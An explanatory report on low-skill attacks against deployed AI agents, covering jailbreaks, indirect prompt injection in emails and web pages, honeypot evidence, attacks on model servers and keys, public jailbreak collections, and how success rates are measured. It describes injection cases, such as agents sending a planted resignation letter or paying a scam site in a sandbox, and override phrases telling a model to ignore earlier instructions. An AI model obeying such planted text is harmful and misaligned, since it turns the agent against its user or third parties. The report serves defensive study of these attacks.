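# Low-skill automated attacks on deployed AI agents and the limits of testing against them

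## AI agents, the attacks on them, and what makes an attack low-skill

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can browse the web, run code, send email and pay for things as well as answer questions. The model takes in text and produces text, and the tools are ordinary software that carries out what the model's text calls for. Companies sell agents as browser assistants, coding tools and email assistants. These products work with their owners' accounts and files, and they also read a lot of text written by strangers, which the strangers can use to interfere with them.

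A low-skill attack requires no expertise because the attacker runs or copies what others have made, such as a prompt from a public list or a free program that sends hundreds of ready-made attacks. Companies that build or buy agents often test them with the same prompts and programs, because these cost little and anyone can repeat the test. The question is how much a company learns about an agent's safety when the agent withstands attacks that anyone can copy.

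### One request, from the user to the action

A user asks an AI assistant to go through the unread mail and answer anything urgent. The assistant can read the user's email, open web pages and send messages. Its software puts the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the request and passes the whole text to the model. The model usually responds first with a call to a tool that fetches the unread messages. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the messages to the text, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent by this loop, as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and feeds the result into the next prompt. The mail assistant's loop ends when the model has called the tool that sends the replies and has written a summary for the user.

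A safeguard is a protection added around the model. Training the model to refuse certain requests doesn't count, because that changes the model itself. A filter checks text before the model reads it or after the model has written it. A confirmation step holds an action back until the user approves it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a step for purchases and outgoing email in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Google describes a layered design for its Gemini assistant, with separate security measures at each stage. Many filters are themselves language models, and NIST points out that attackers can target these too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

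A surface is a setting in which an agent meets untrusted content. The mail assistant has two, the inbox and the browser, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in attacking agents. They built 18 scenarios with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the attacker's text appeared somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as a customer review, a comment in a code repository or an advertisement on a page.

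### Three places to attack

Anyone who can type into the assistant, including any customer, can attack it through the prompt. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two groups. Some put the request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, such as an encoding or an uncommon language. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, often through role-play. In a related attack, direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's, for example to make a company's help desk agent misuse its tools.

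An attacker can also target an assistant without using it, through indirect prompt injection. This means planting instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act for the attacker. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. In a scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of the user's mail, so the user has no reason to look further.

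These attacks work because the model receives instructions and data as a single run of text. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which a database runs text from an input field as a command. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is often the person harmed. Some planted instructions include a jailbreak, but they need not request anything a model would normally refuse. Sending a letter or marking a message as read is routine for a mail assistant, so training against harmful requests does not by itself cover such instructions. A confirmation step might stop the letter, but one is unlikely to appear before a message is marked as read.

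The third place is the server software and access keys around the model. The assistant's software runs on a server and connects to the model's provider with an access key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. It also holds keys to the inbox. Someone who finds the server open to the internet, or a key in a published file, may be able to run the model at the owner's expense or read the stored mail. The owner's prompt filters do not stop this, because the intruder bypasses them. This is conventional computer intrusion. NIST mentions it only briefly, noting that studies of real vulnerabilities support examining the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage. A test that only sends prompts to the assistant does not cover the server software or the keys.

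### Static and adaptive attacks, and how testers count successes

A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance and does not change in response to the target. It is usually a copied jailbreak. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on the target's responses or known defences. Some researchers define "adaptive" more narrowly, which can mislead readers who compare results. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, classes a published method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning as adaptive. In this method, one model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones according to the target's replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, class the same method as generic and not adaptive, because nobody has fitted it to the particular defence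 under test. A vendor who claims that a product withstood "adaptive attacks" could therefore be using either definition.

A scanner is a program that sends many prepared or generated attacks to a target and reports which succeeded. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled *garak*, a free scanner, on Nmap, which sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. They wanted non-experts to be able to check a model for specific weaknesses. Many of garak's attacks follow a set plan, but some respond to the target, so a scanner's attacks are not always static.

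The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. For most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used two judges together. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the judge finds that the attacker achieved their goal.

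An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether the tester counts attempts or attacker goals. In an invented example, a tester writes ten emails, each with planted instructions for a different goal, and runs the mail assistant five times on each because a model's output varies from run to run. The judge finds four successes in the 50 attempts, three with one email and one with another. The success rate is 8% by attempts (4 of 50) but 20% by goals reached at least once (2 of 10). The rates also depend on what the judge counts as a success. Suppose that in the lone success with the second email, the assistant tried to send a message and the confirmation step held it back. If the judge counts only sent mail instead of every call to the send tool, the two rates fall to 6% and 10%, although the assistant's behavior is the same.

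Repeating an attack raises the chance that it will succeed at least once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on a single try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a study that drew 392 responses for every request. With that many tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The study compared its result with that of a rival method that got one response per request.

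Even a success rate "per attempt" depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues give rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for 13 models, and the rate over the whole competition was 3.2% (8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts). But participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attack for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

### Skill, automation, resources and adaptation

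Descriptions of attackers often conflate the person's skill, the share of the work done by a machine, the money and time spent, and whether the attack adapts. In particular, they often use "automated" to mean "unskilled". The attacker that OpenAI built to test Atlas was automated, but building it took specialists, large amounts of computing power and access that only the vendor has. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves through trial and reward. The attacking model proposes a planted text, a simulator runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and the attacking model revises the text and tries again. According to OpenAI, the attacks can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that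 its human testers had not found. OpenAI's post gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how often the attacks work. The resignation letter came from this system.

The opposite case is a person without expertise who runs an adaptive tool. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four commercially or freely available models a written instruction to jailbreak another model, then did not intervene further. Each attacking model opened with a greeting and had ten turns to obtain an answer to a harmful request, adjusting its approach to the replies. They conclude that the method demands no technical expertise. Their 97.14% success rate counts a request as successful if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the most harmful grade of answer, which happened for 68 of 70 requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model by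 the AI company Anthropic, gave such an answer to only 2 of the 70. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Franco offers newer evidence from attacks on three 2026 Anthropic models using the free tool HackAgent. The models did not have the tools of an agent. Again, a model carried out the attacks without a human expert, and most of the attacks that succeeded did so within one or two rounds of revision.

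The attacks in both studies still depend on expertise. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote persuasion strategies into their instruction, and they observe that the attacking models added little of their own. Someone skilled worked out the method once, and others can reuse it by copying the instruction. A jailbreak on a public list can be reused in the same way, but it is a fixed prompt, whereas the newer tools can keep adjusting to the target.

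The effect of adaptation is easy to confuse with the effect of money and time, because an attack that adapts usually also makes more tries. Franco reports that static templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and tree search in 8.52%. These rates are not directly comparable, because a whole search with its many prompts counts as one attempt, while each of six static templates counts separately for every request. Counted by request, the 80 static successes cover at most 80 of the 7,826 harmful requests, or about 1%. Tree search's advantage is then at least eightfold, compared with about fiftyfold when counted by attempt, and some of it may come from sending more prompts.

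An attacker can achieve a good deal without skill or adaptation by repeating the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The model is old, and the researchers found that many of the requests were not really harmful, so the figure is a poor measure of danger, but it does show how much repetition alone can raise a success rate.

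A static attack can also be new. In another of Franco's attacks, a model rewrites each request once in a persuasive form and receives no feedback from the target. This is static by the definition above, but every prompt is new, so a filter that looks for copies of published jailbreaks would find none. The attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% for tree search on the same model. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.

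A buyer who hears that a vendor has tested an agent with automated attacks therefore learns about only one of the four points. Nasr and colleagues treat fixed prompt sets and small computing budgets as separate faults in how researchers test defences, and correcting one does not correct the other. NIST also cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with more time, more resources or better luck.

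## What automated attackers are seen doing to AI systems online

Most evidence about attacks on AI systems outside the laboratory comes from security companies. Some put decoy servers online and record what strangers send them, while others search public web pages for instructions aimed at AI agents. Both methods record attempts but rarely show whether an attack would have worked on a real product. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and they often claim more than their counts support.

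### Honeypots posing as open model servers

A honeypot is a decoy system that records who attacks it and how. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so its operator can treat every visitor as suspicious. Many AI honeypots imitate Ollama, a free program that runs a language model on its owner's machine and takes requests over a network. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains how real Ollama servers become open to strangers. The official package for Docker, a popular way of running server software, accepts requests from any address. A normal installation accepts them only from the machine it runs on, but tutorials routinely tell users to remove that restriction. Ollama does not require a password by default, so anyone who finds an open server can use its models, copy them or delete them.

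GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Most came from two campaigns.

In one campaign, attackers tried to make servers connect to an address the attackers controlled. Ollama downloads models from an online registry on request, so they asked it to download one from that address. A connection to the address showed that outsiders could make the server contact any machine they chose, a weakness called server-side request forgery. The attackers tried a similar method on software that receives text messages. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them carried the same technical fingerprint. GreyNoise infers that the attackers shared a tool, probably the free vulnerability scanner Nuclei. It thinks they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn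 money by reporting flaws, because they detected the connections through a public callback service that such people commonly use. But GreyNoise is less sure that all of the activity was innocent, because of the campaign's scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas.

The other campaign began on 28 December 2025. In eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of all the sessions the honeypots recorded over the whole period. The scanner tried more than 73 models by name, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that cannot run on Ollama, because it was looking for misconfigured proxies. A company may run a proxy that holds its paid access keys and passes its employees' requests on to the model providers. If the proxy does not check who is sending the requests, strangers can use the models at the company's expense. The scanner sent harmless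 prompts, probably to identify the model without setting off an alarm. It sent "hi" 32,716 times and asked 27,778 times how many states the United States has.

Nobody in this second campaign tried to make a model do something it would refuse. GreyNoise still attributes the campaign to a professional, because the same two addresses had a history of attempts to exploit more than 200 known software flaws. This evidence is circumstantial, since rented addresses can change hands. If GreyNoise is right, a professional was running a low-skill attack, and defenders can infer little about who sent the requests from how simple they were.

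From 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, saw the same kind of traffic on decoys that imitated Ollama and three other programs. About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only checked whether a server was running and which version it had, usually with a greeting. About 31,000 more, from about 1,000 addresses, read the list of available models. In 446 requests, visitors asked the model to identify itself. Some visitors tested what the system could do, for example by asking it to list files or reveal its system prompt, but Zenity Labs gives no count for these tests. It classes all of this traffic as reconnaissance and found no attempt in it to exploit a software flaw.

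Here too, a few machines made a large share of the requests. One sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models. Another sent about 23,000 greetings while cycling through 40 access keys, including a well-known default. Request totals are therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers. Zenity Labs suspects a broad malicious campaign, partly because nobody has verified the visitors' intentions, which could equally be harmless. Its better evidence is that threat intelligence services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious.

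*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a university study with no product to sell, reports a similar result. Its decoys ran for 84 days on cloud and university networks and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most of the activity was automated discovery of servers and their models, but there were also attempts to break into the server, install cryptocurrency miners and inject prompts. The decoys had no language model behind them, so they could not show whether a model would have followed an injected prompt.

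Honeypots attract people who scan the internet indiscriminately. Someone who wants a particular company's data has no reason to visit one, so honeypots cannot show how common targeted attacks are. They also record attacks only on the kinds of software they imitate. A commercial mail assistant usually runs on its vendor's servers, so only the vendor is likely to have a record if a customer types a jailbreak into it or a stranger emails its user planted instructions.

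Honeypots can also distort estimates of how many real servers are at risk. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found that more than half of the hosts with an open Ollama server were on a single Amazon network. Censys suspected that some of these hosts were honeypots because each ran many unrelated services.

### Instructions planted in web pages

Attackers who use public web pages for indirect prompt injection leave their instructions where outsiders can find them. Google searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. A program first picked out pages with common prompt-injection phrases. Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases to explain the attack. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious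 text and assess whether it belonged to the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

Much of the rest was not a serious attack. Some site owners hid joke instructions, such as one to change the assistant's tone, and others told AI summarizers what context to add. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it shows is a site owner's experiment. Several pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to succeed.

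Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more cases in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not mention adjusting for snapshot size, which varies. The increase suggests growing interest in these attacks but does not establish how likely an agent is to encounter one.

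The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week of April 2026, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten live websites that Forcepoint found by searching for four stock phrases, which either tell a model to ignore earlier instructions or address it as a language model. One page instructs the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another steers it to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete a directory. Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real action follows, but he gives no evidence that any agent obeyed the instructions on these sites.

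Several of the ten also look more like a site owner's work than a criminal's. One hidden paragraph asks AI systems to credit the site's author by name and keep repeating the word "cows". Another tells them to refuse questions about the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn. A third imitates an internal Anthropic control code and is labeled as AI humor. Sewani treats these as attacks on the user who asked for a summary, and they would spoil the summary, but someone defending their writing against AI summaries poses a different danger from someone who wants the user's money.

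*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mixture. The most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). More than a third of the instructions (37.8%) were in plain sight on the page. The researchers rated severity by what the attacker seemed to want, because they had little information about which attacks succeed. This can make a crude attack look serious. For example, a one-line hidden comment telling the agent to delete its database is rated critical.

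These collections overlap, so adding the companies' counts together would count some sites twice. The page that demands $5,000 is in both Forcepoint's list and Unit 42's, and a page selling running shoes to agents is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

### A payment scam and its sandbox test

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two clearly criminal campaigns. It goes further than the other reports because the company also built an agent and showed it the malicious pages.

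The first is a fake documentation site for a Python package. Its author filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when developers or their agents searched for help with an error. The author also placed text outside the visible area telling agents that a $3 license will fix the error, and repeated the claim, with a payment link, in data meant for search engines. The page can also start a small cryptocurrency transfer and then display a fake license key. Human visitors see the same demand for payment. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website.

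Zscaler's test agent could browse the web and make payments, and it was instructed to decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler tested it with 26 language models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money. Four of the models (about 15%) paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. That percentage is a share of models, not a success rate per attempt. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, and a model that refused once might pay on another run.

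The researchers also gave the agent no spending limit, a safeguard that real products may have. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested to SC Media that the scammers ask for only $1 to $5 to stay within typical limits and avoid fraud alerts, but the test could not check this. It also had no confirmation step like the one OpenAI describes for purchases in Atlas. The visible page asks for the payment too, so the models may have fallen for an ordinary scam rather than followed the hidden instructions. Testing the page without the hidden text would have shown which happened, but Zscaler reports no such comparison.

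The second campaign imitates DeBank, a website where people track their cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contains hidden text for language models that describes it as the official one. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which pages they trusted. No model accepted the fake when the real site was included. One model failed in each of the two conditions without it. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared with other web sources but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler combines these results as two failures among 26 models.

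None of this shows that anyone lost money to the scam through an agent. The wallet named on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asks for, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database that includes an AI-generated entry on the campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). The entry states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but the Zscaler research it cites documents the websites and a test with no real funds.

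### Whether "low sophistication" describes the attackers or the search

Google concluded that the attacks it found were low in sophistication. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw signs of shared tools. But both companies began by searching for well-known phrases, and such a search is likely to miss an instruction written in ordinary language that suits the page. Google then used Gemini and human reviewers to check the search results, which reduced false alarms but could not recover missed attacks. Google acknowledges that it may miss uncommon wording.

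A narrower conclusion of Google's is better supported. Google saw no significant use of the working prompts for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. A signature search is good at finding published wording, provided that someone adds it to the list of patterns. So by early 2026, few people seem to have been copying the best published attacks onto ordinary web pages.

The archive also has gaps. Common Crawl skips websites that require a login or block crawlers, including most major social networks, and no public archive contains private email, which an attacker would use to reach one person's mail assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study that searched part of the October 2025 archive, notes that the crawl can also miss servers that no other page links to. The researchers therefore added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, two services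 that scan the internet directly. They selected these records by known signs of prompt injection, so the additions extend the search to new places but not to new wording.

Some attackers try to hide the instructions they plant. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page advertising fake military glasses that contained 24 injections, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker put invisible characters between letters, split commands across parts of the page, encoded them and repeated them in several languages. Some of the text appeared only after the page loaded in a browser, so a search of stored page source could miss it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad reviewer.

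It is hard to infer the author's skill even from this page. The code labels each of its methods, which could mean that someone worked through a published list. SC Media observes that the code of the payment scam Zscaler reported has the excessive comments typical of AI-generated code, and Google suspects that an automated marketing tool wrote one of the more elaborate prompts it found. An elaborate page may therefore take little effort to make. But an attacker could test a short, plain instruction for weeks on a private copy of an agent before publishing it. A crawl would collect only the finished text, so researchers cannot tell from it whether someone copied an attack or adapted it to a particular product.

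Organizations' own records could supply some of the missing evidence. But *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article about GreyNoise's findings, argues that most organizations are not looking for attacks on their AI systems and would not notice one. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks fail.

### From finding a server to using it

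The honeypot visitors who go beyond reconnaissance mostly attack the software around the model. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's honeypots. Many were aimed at LiteLLM, a free gateway program that can hold a company's keys to several model providers. A serious flaw in LiteLLM became public on 10 April 2026, and the first attempts to exploit it reached the honeypots within five days. Nearly 600 requests from eight addresses followed over six weeks. In a separate campaign, attackers tried almost 3,000 times to make the gateway send its stored keys to their own servers. Zenity Labs counted about nine reconnaissance requests for every attack attempt in the report, although the two counts may not cover the same honeypots and dates.

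Newer data suggest that such attacks are growing quickly. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports figures from honeypots run by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. One program can make millions of attempts, so the number of attackers need not have grown ninefold. Attackers also had new flaws to exploit, and almost half of the attack methods AWS identified used flaws published that year.

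Some attacks on server software have succeeded outside honeypots. Microsoft (2026) describes three compromises of AI systems. In one, intruders collected secrets and database records from a LiteLLM gateway and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft thinks they probably got in through flaws in the gateway, which would not require tricking a model.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports the clearest exception to this pattern. Attackers sent Wiz's decoys prompts meant to make an agent run a command on its server. The command contacted an address the attacker controlled, so the attacker could confirm it had run without seeing any output. In successful sessions, the attacker then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Many of these callbacks went through the same kind of public service that had led GreyNoise to suspect researchers, so using such a service does not show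 that a visitor is harmless. Wiz does not say how many sessions there were. It did not capture the prompts, but reconstructed their likely wording from the commands that ran and from published examples.

Wiz also saw intruders read a LiteLLM gateway's master key from its memory while it was running. That takes detailed knowledge of how LiteLLM works, but Wiz notes that whoever designed the attack tool may have had that knowledge, rather than the person using it.

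AWS recorded an attempt in August 2026 to manipulate agents indirectly. A visitor tried to load false tool descriptions onto a decoy MCP server (MCP servers connect agents to tools). The descriptions contained instructions for agents to send credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore their safety rules. The visitor failed to register the descriptions, and AWS saw no agent use them.

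Attackers sent a jailbreak to a honeypot run by the security company Symantec in the summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). They mistook the decoy for an unprotected model and sent it the full instructions of their attack agent, which was to use the model to plan break-ins elsewhere for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The jailbreak, included in those instructions, presented the theft of passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. It was meant to make a commercial model help the attackers against other victims, whereas the attacks on a mail assistant described earlier turn the agent against its own user.

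Symantec obtained the instructions, not a record of successful break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* points out that the honeypot did not run the attackers' tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* nonetheless reports that the criminals were able to steal sensitive data, but adds that Symantec does not say how many victims the agent compromised. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques. It was more concerned that anyone with the finished agent could run a broad campaign with less skill than before.

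Attackers now also use agents to look for keys. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a campaign that Amazon's honeypots recorded between 3 October and mid-November 2026. The agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted stored keys, checked which ones still worked and saved those for later. They tried known flaws, default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the attackers used a free, open-source tool. Amazon could not verify every result the agents reported.

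Someone with a working key can use it without any further attack, or sell the access to others, as Cohen and Fogel (2026) found in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. An attacker who wants access to use or sell does not need a jailbreak until they have reached a model, and often not even then. Most of the more than 127,000 requests to Symantec's honeypot were attempts to find model servers, try stolen keys or find exposed configuration files. Honeypots cannot measure how often people try to jailbreak commercial products, but much of the traffic they record comes from attackers searching for open servers and working keys without trying to jailbreak a model.

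## Public jailbreak collections: how they grow, spread and go stale

Someone who wants a jailbreak rarely has to write one. People have posted jailbreaks online since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and researchers and hobbyists have gathered many of them into public collections that anyone can copy or load into a scanner. Developers use the same collections to train their models and filters, so a published jailbreak tends to work less well as it ages. It also becomes a worse test, since a model may refuse it only because the developer has seen it before.

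### Where the prompts come from

Forums and chat groups supplied many of the early prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way, and three people checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand.

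Many of the 1,405 prompts are versions of one another. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair and sorted the prompts into 131 families, of which only 11 had nine or more members. Running the whole collection therefore tests far fewer than 1,405 different ideas. Most contributors seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

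Games can produce far more prompts. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player protects a pretend bank account by writing instructions that should make a language model say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to make the model say this without knowing the code. The game collected 563,349 attacks, but only 294,680 were distinct, so nearly half repeated earlier ones. From the first 127,000 attacks, the researchers selected 775 pairs of attack and defence for a benchmark that tests whether a model's instructions can be overridden, and 569 for one that tests whether the model can be made to reveal the code. Competitions such as the one Dziemian and colleagues ran collect attacks in a similar way.

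Other prompts come from researchers who write them for a benchmark, or from bug bounties. Bounty reports usually go to the company first and may never become public.

The collections also contain prompts taken from one another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) combined 500 forum jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 with two other public sets, one of them JailbreakBench, a research benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) took jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and from JailbreakChat, a website that Shen and colleagues had already searched. A vendor who reports good results on several collections may have tested many of the same prompts more than once.

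### The life of a published jailbreak

A jailbreak template has a blank space where the user pastes a harmful request, changing nothing else. Piet and colleagues think most public jailbreaks are templates, because a jailbreak written for a single request takes more effort and is no use to anyone else.

According to Shen and colleagues, a new jailbreak template usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One family of templates took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites because its users asked each other not to post it publicly, where developers might notice it. But from September 2023, the websites carried about three quarters of the new jailbreaks. JailbreakChat let users vote on which prompts worked, so a visitor with no experience could start with the most popular ones.

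Popular jailbreaks worked only slightly better than less popular ones. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, prompts from the 11 large families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, and a sample from the small families succeeded in 64.4%. A tester who uses only famous jailbreaks will therefore miss others that work about as well.

People also reword and combine what they copy. In Tensor Trust, players could see the attacks on their own accounts and reuse the best parts. At first, most players ordered the model to grant access. Within weeks, many had switched to a particular role-play, and later to a rare string of characters that made GPT-3.5 ignore its instructions. The string had already appeared in a published list of text that the model could not repeat. Researchers have automated this step too. *Don't Listen To Me (2024)* sorts existing jailbreaks by strategy,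 describes a study in which 92 people of varied expertise wrote their own, and uses the results to build a program that generates new ones.

Templates are easy to put into a scanner because a program can fill the blank with each test request in turn. New jailbreaks may now reach scanners soon after they are posted. According to its listing on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, one package continuously collects live jailbreaks from more than 15 open-web sources and runs them against the user's own model. The package's maker wrote that description, which does not show how many of the collected prompts work.

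Developers use the prompts as training data. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so Piet and colleagues recommend a separate filter that a developer can update every week. Public datasets are used for testing as well as training. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails (2026)* describes a filter trained on one public dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested for jailbreaks on another, WildJailbreak. The researchers count this as a test on unfamiliar data, but datasets that share no prompts can still contain the same techniques.

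A jailbreak's success rate can fall suddenly. Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The large families of jailbreaks succeeded in an average of 68.5% of attempts on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The best single prompt's rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. Using a jailbreak had become worse, on average, than using none, since the November version answered 41.6% of the same questions without one. Many of those questions asked for things it often provided anyway, such as legal advice or campaign material.

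### Why old jailbreaks keep working elsewhere

OpenAI's November change protected people who used the November version. The researchers could still send prompts to the March version, and a company whose product had not moved off it would have kept the old weakness.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are harder to fix. The developer can release a better version but cannot change copies already downloaded. Many of the open Ollama servers described earlier run such copies, and their owners may never replace them. Each owner also has to add any filter themselves, whereas a company that hosts its own model can add one filter that covers every user.

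Some jailbreaks also work on models they were not written for. Almost all the prompts in one large website's collection targeted ChatGPT. But when Shen and colleagues tried their ChatGPT jailbreaks on Google's PaLM 2 and two open-weight models, ChatGLM and Vicuna, the best prompt for each model succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts. The best prompt for a fourth model, Dolly, reached 94%, but this is weak evidence of transfer because Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

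A likely reason is that these models share the abilities the jailbreaks exploit. Role-play prompts work on models that can follow instructions and stay in character, and developers train nearly all chat models to do both. An attack that depends on a quirk of one model, like the rare string in Tensor Trust, is less likely to work on others. Toyer and colleagues found that attacks from their game often worked on several models, but their benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often, because they include only attacks that had already worked on at least two of three reference models.

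### What people were selling in 2025 and 2026

Security companies supply nearly all the recent evidence on the trade in jailbreaks, and they rarely check whether the jailbreaks work. The security company Bitsight studied forums, code repositories, Telegram channels and private messages from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that people were still sharing jailbreaks from 2023, and shows a forum post offering one free. She describes the early sharing as largely unverified and says the prompts often failed. Newer users were building repeatable routines for disguising a request, retrying it automatically and testing it on several models. Stevens gives no counts, so it is unclear whether this describes a few enthusiasts or a large part of the market.

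In *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, Bitsight also notes a growing interest in private prompts, models without restrictions and stolen access. The demand for private prompts makes sense if published ones stop working, since developers would not yet have seen the private ones. But a prompt sold to many customers will not stay private for long. According to the security company ZeroFox, a user of a criminal forum said in June 2026 that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreaks cheaply. That is one person's claim, and such cheap, openly sold prompts are probably not very exclusive.

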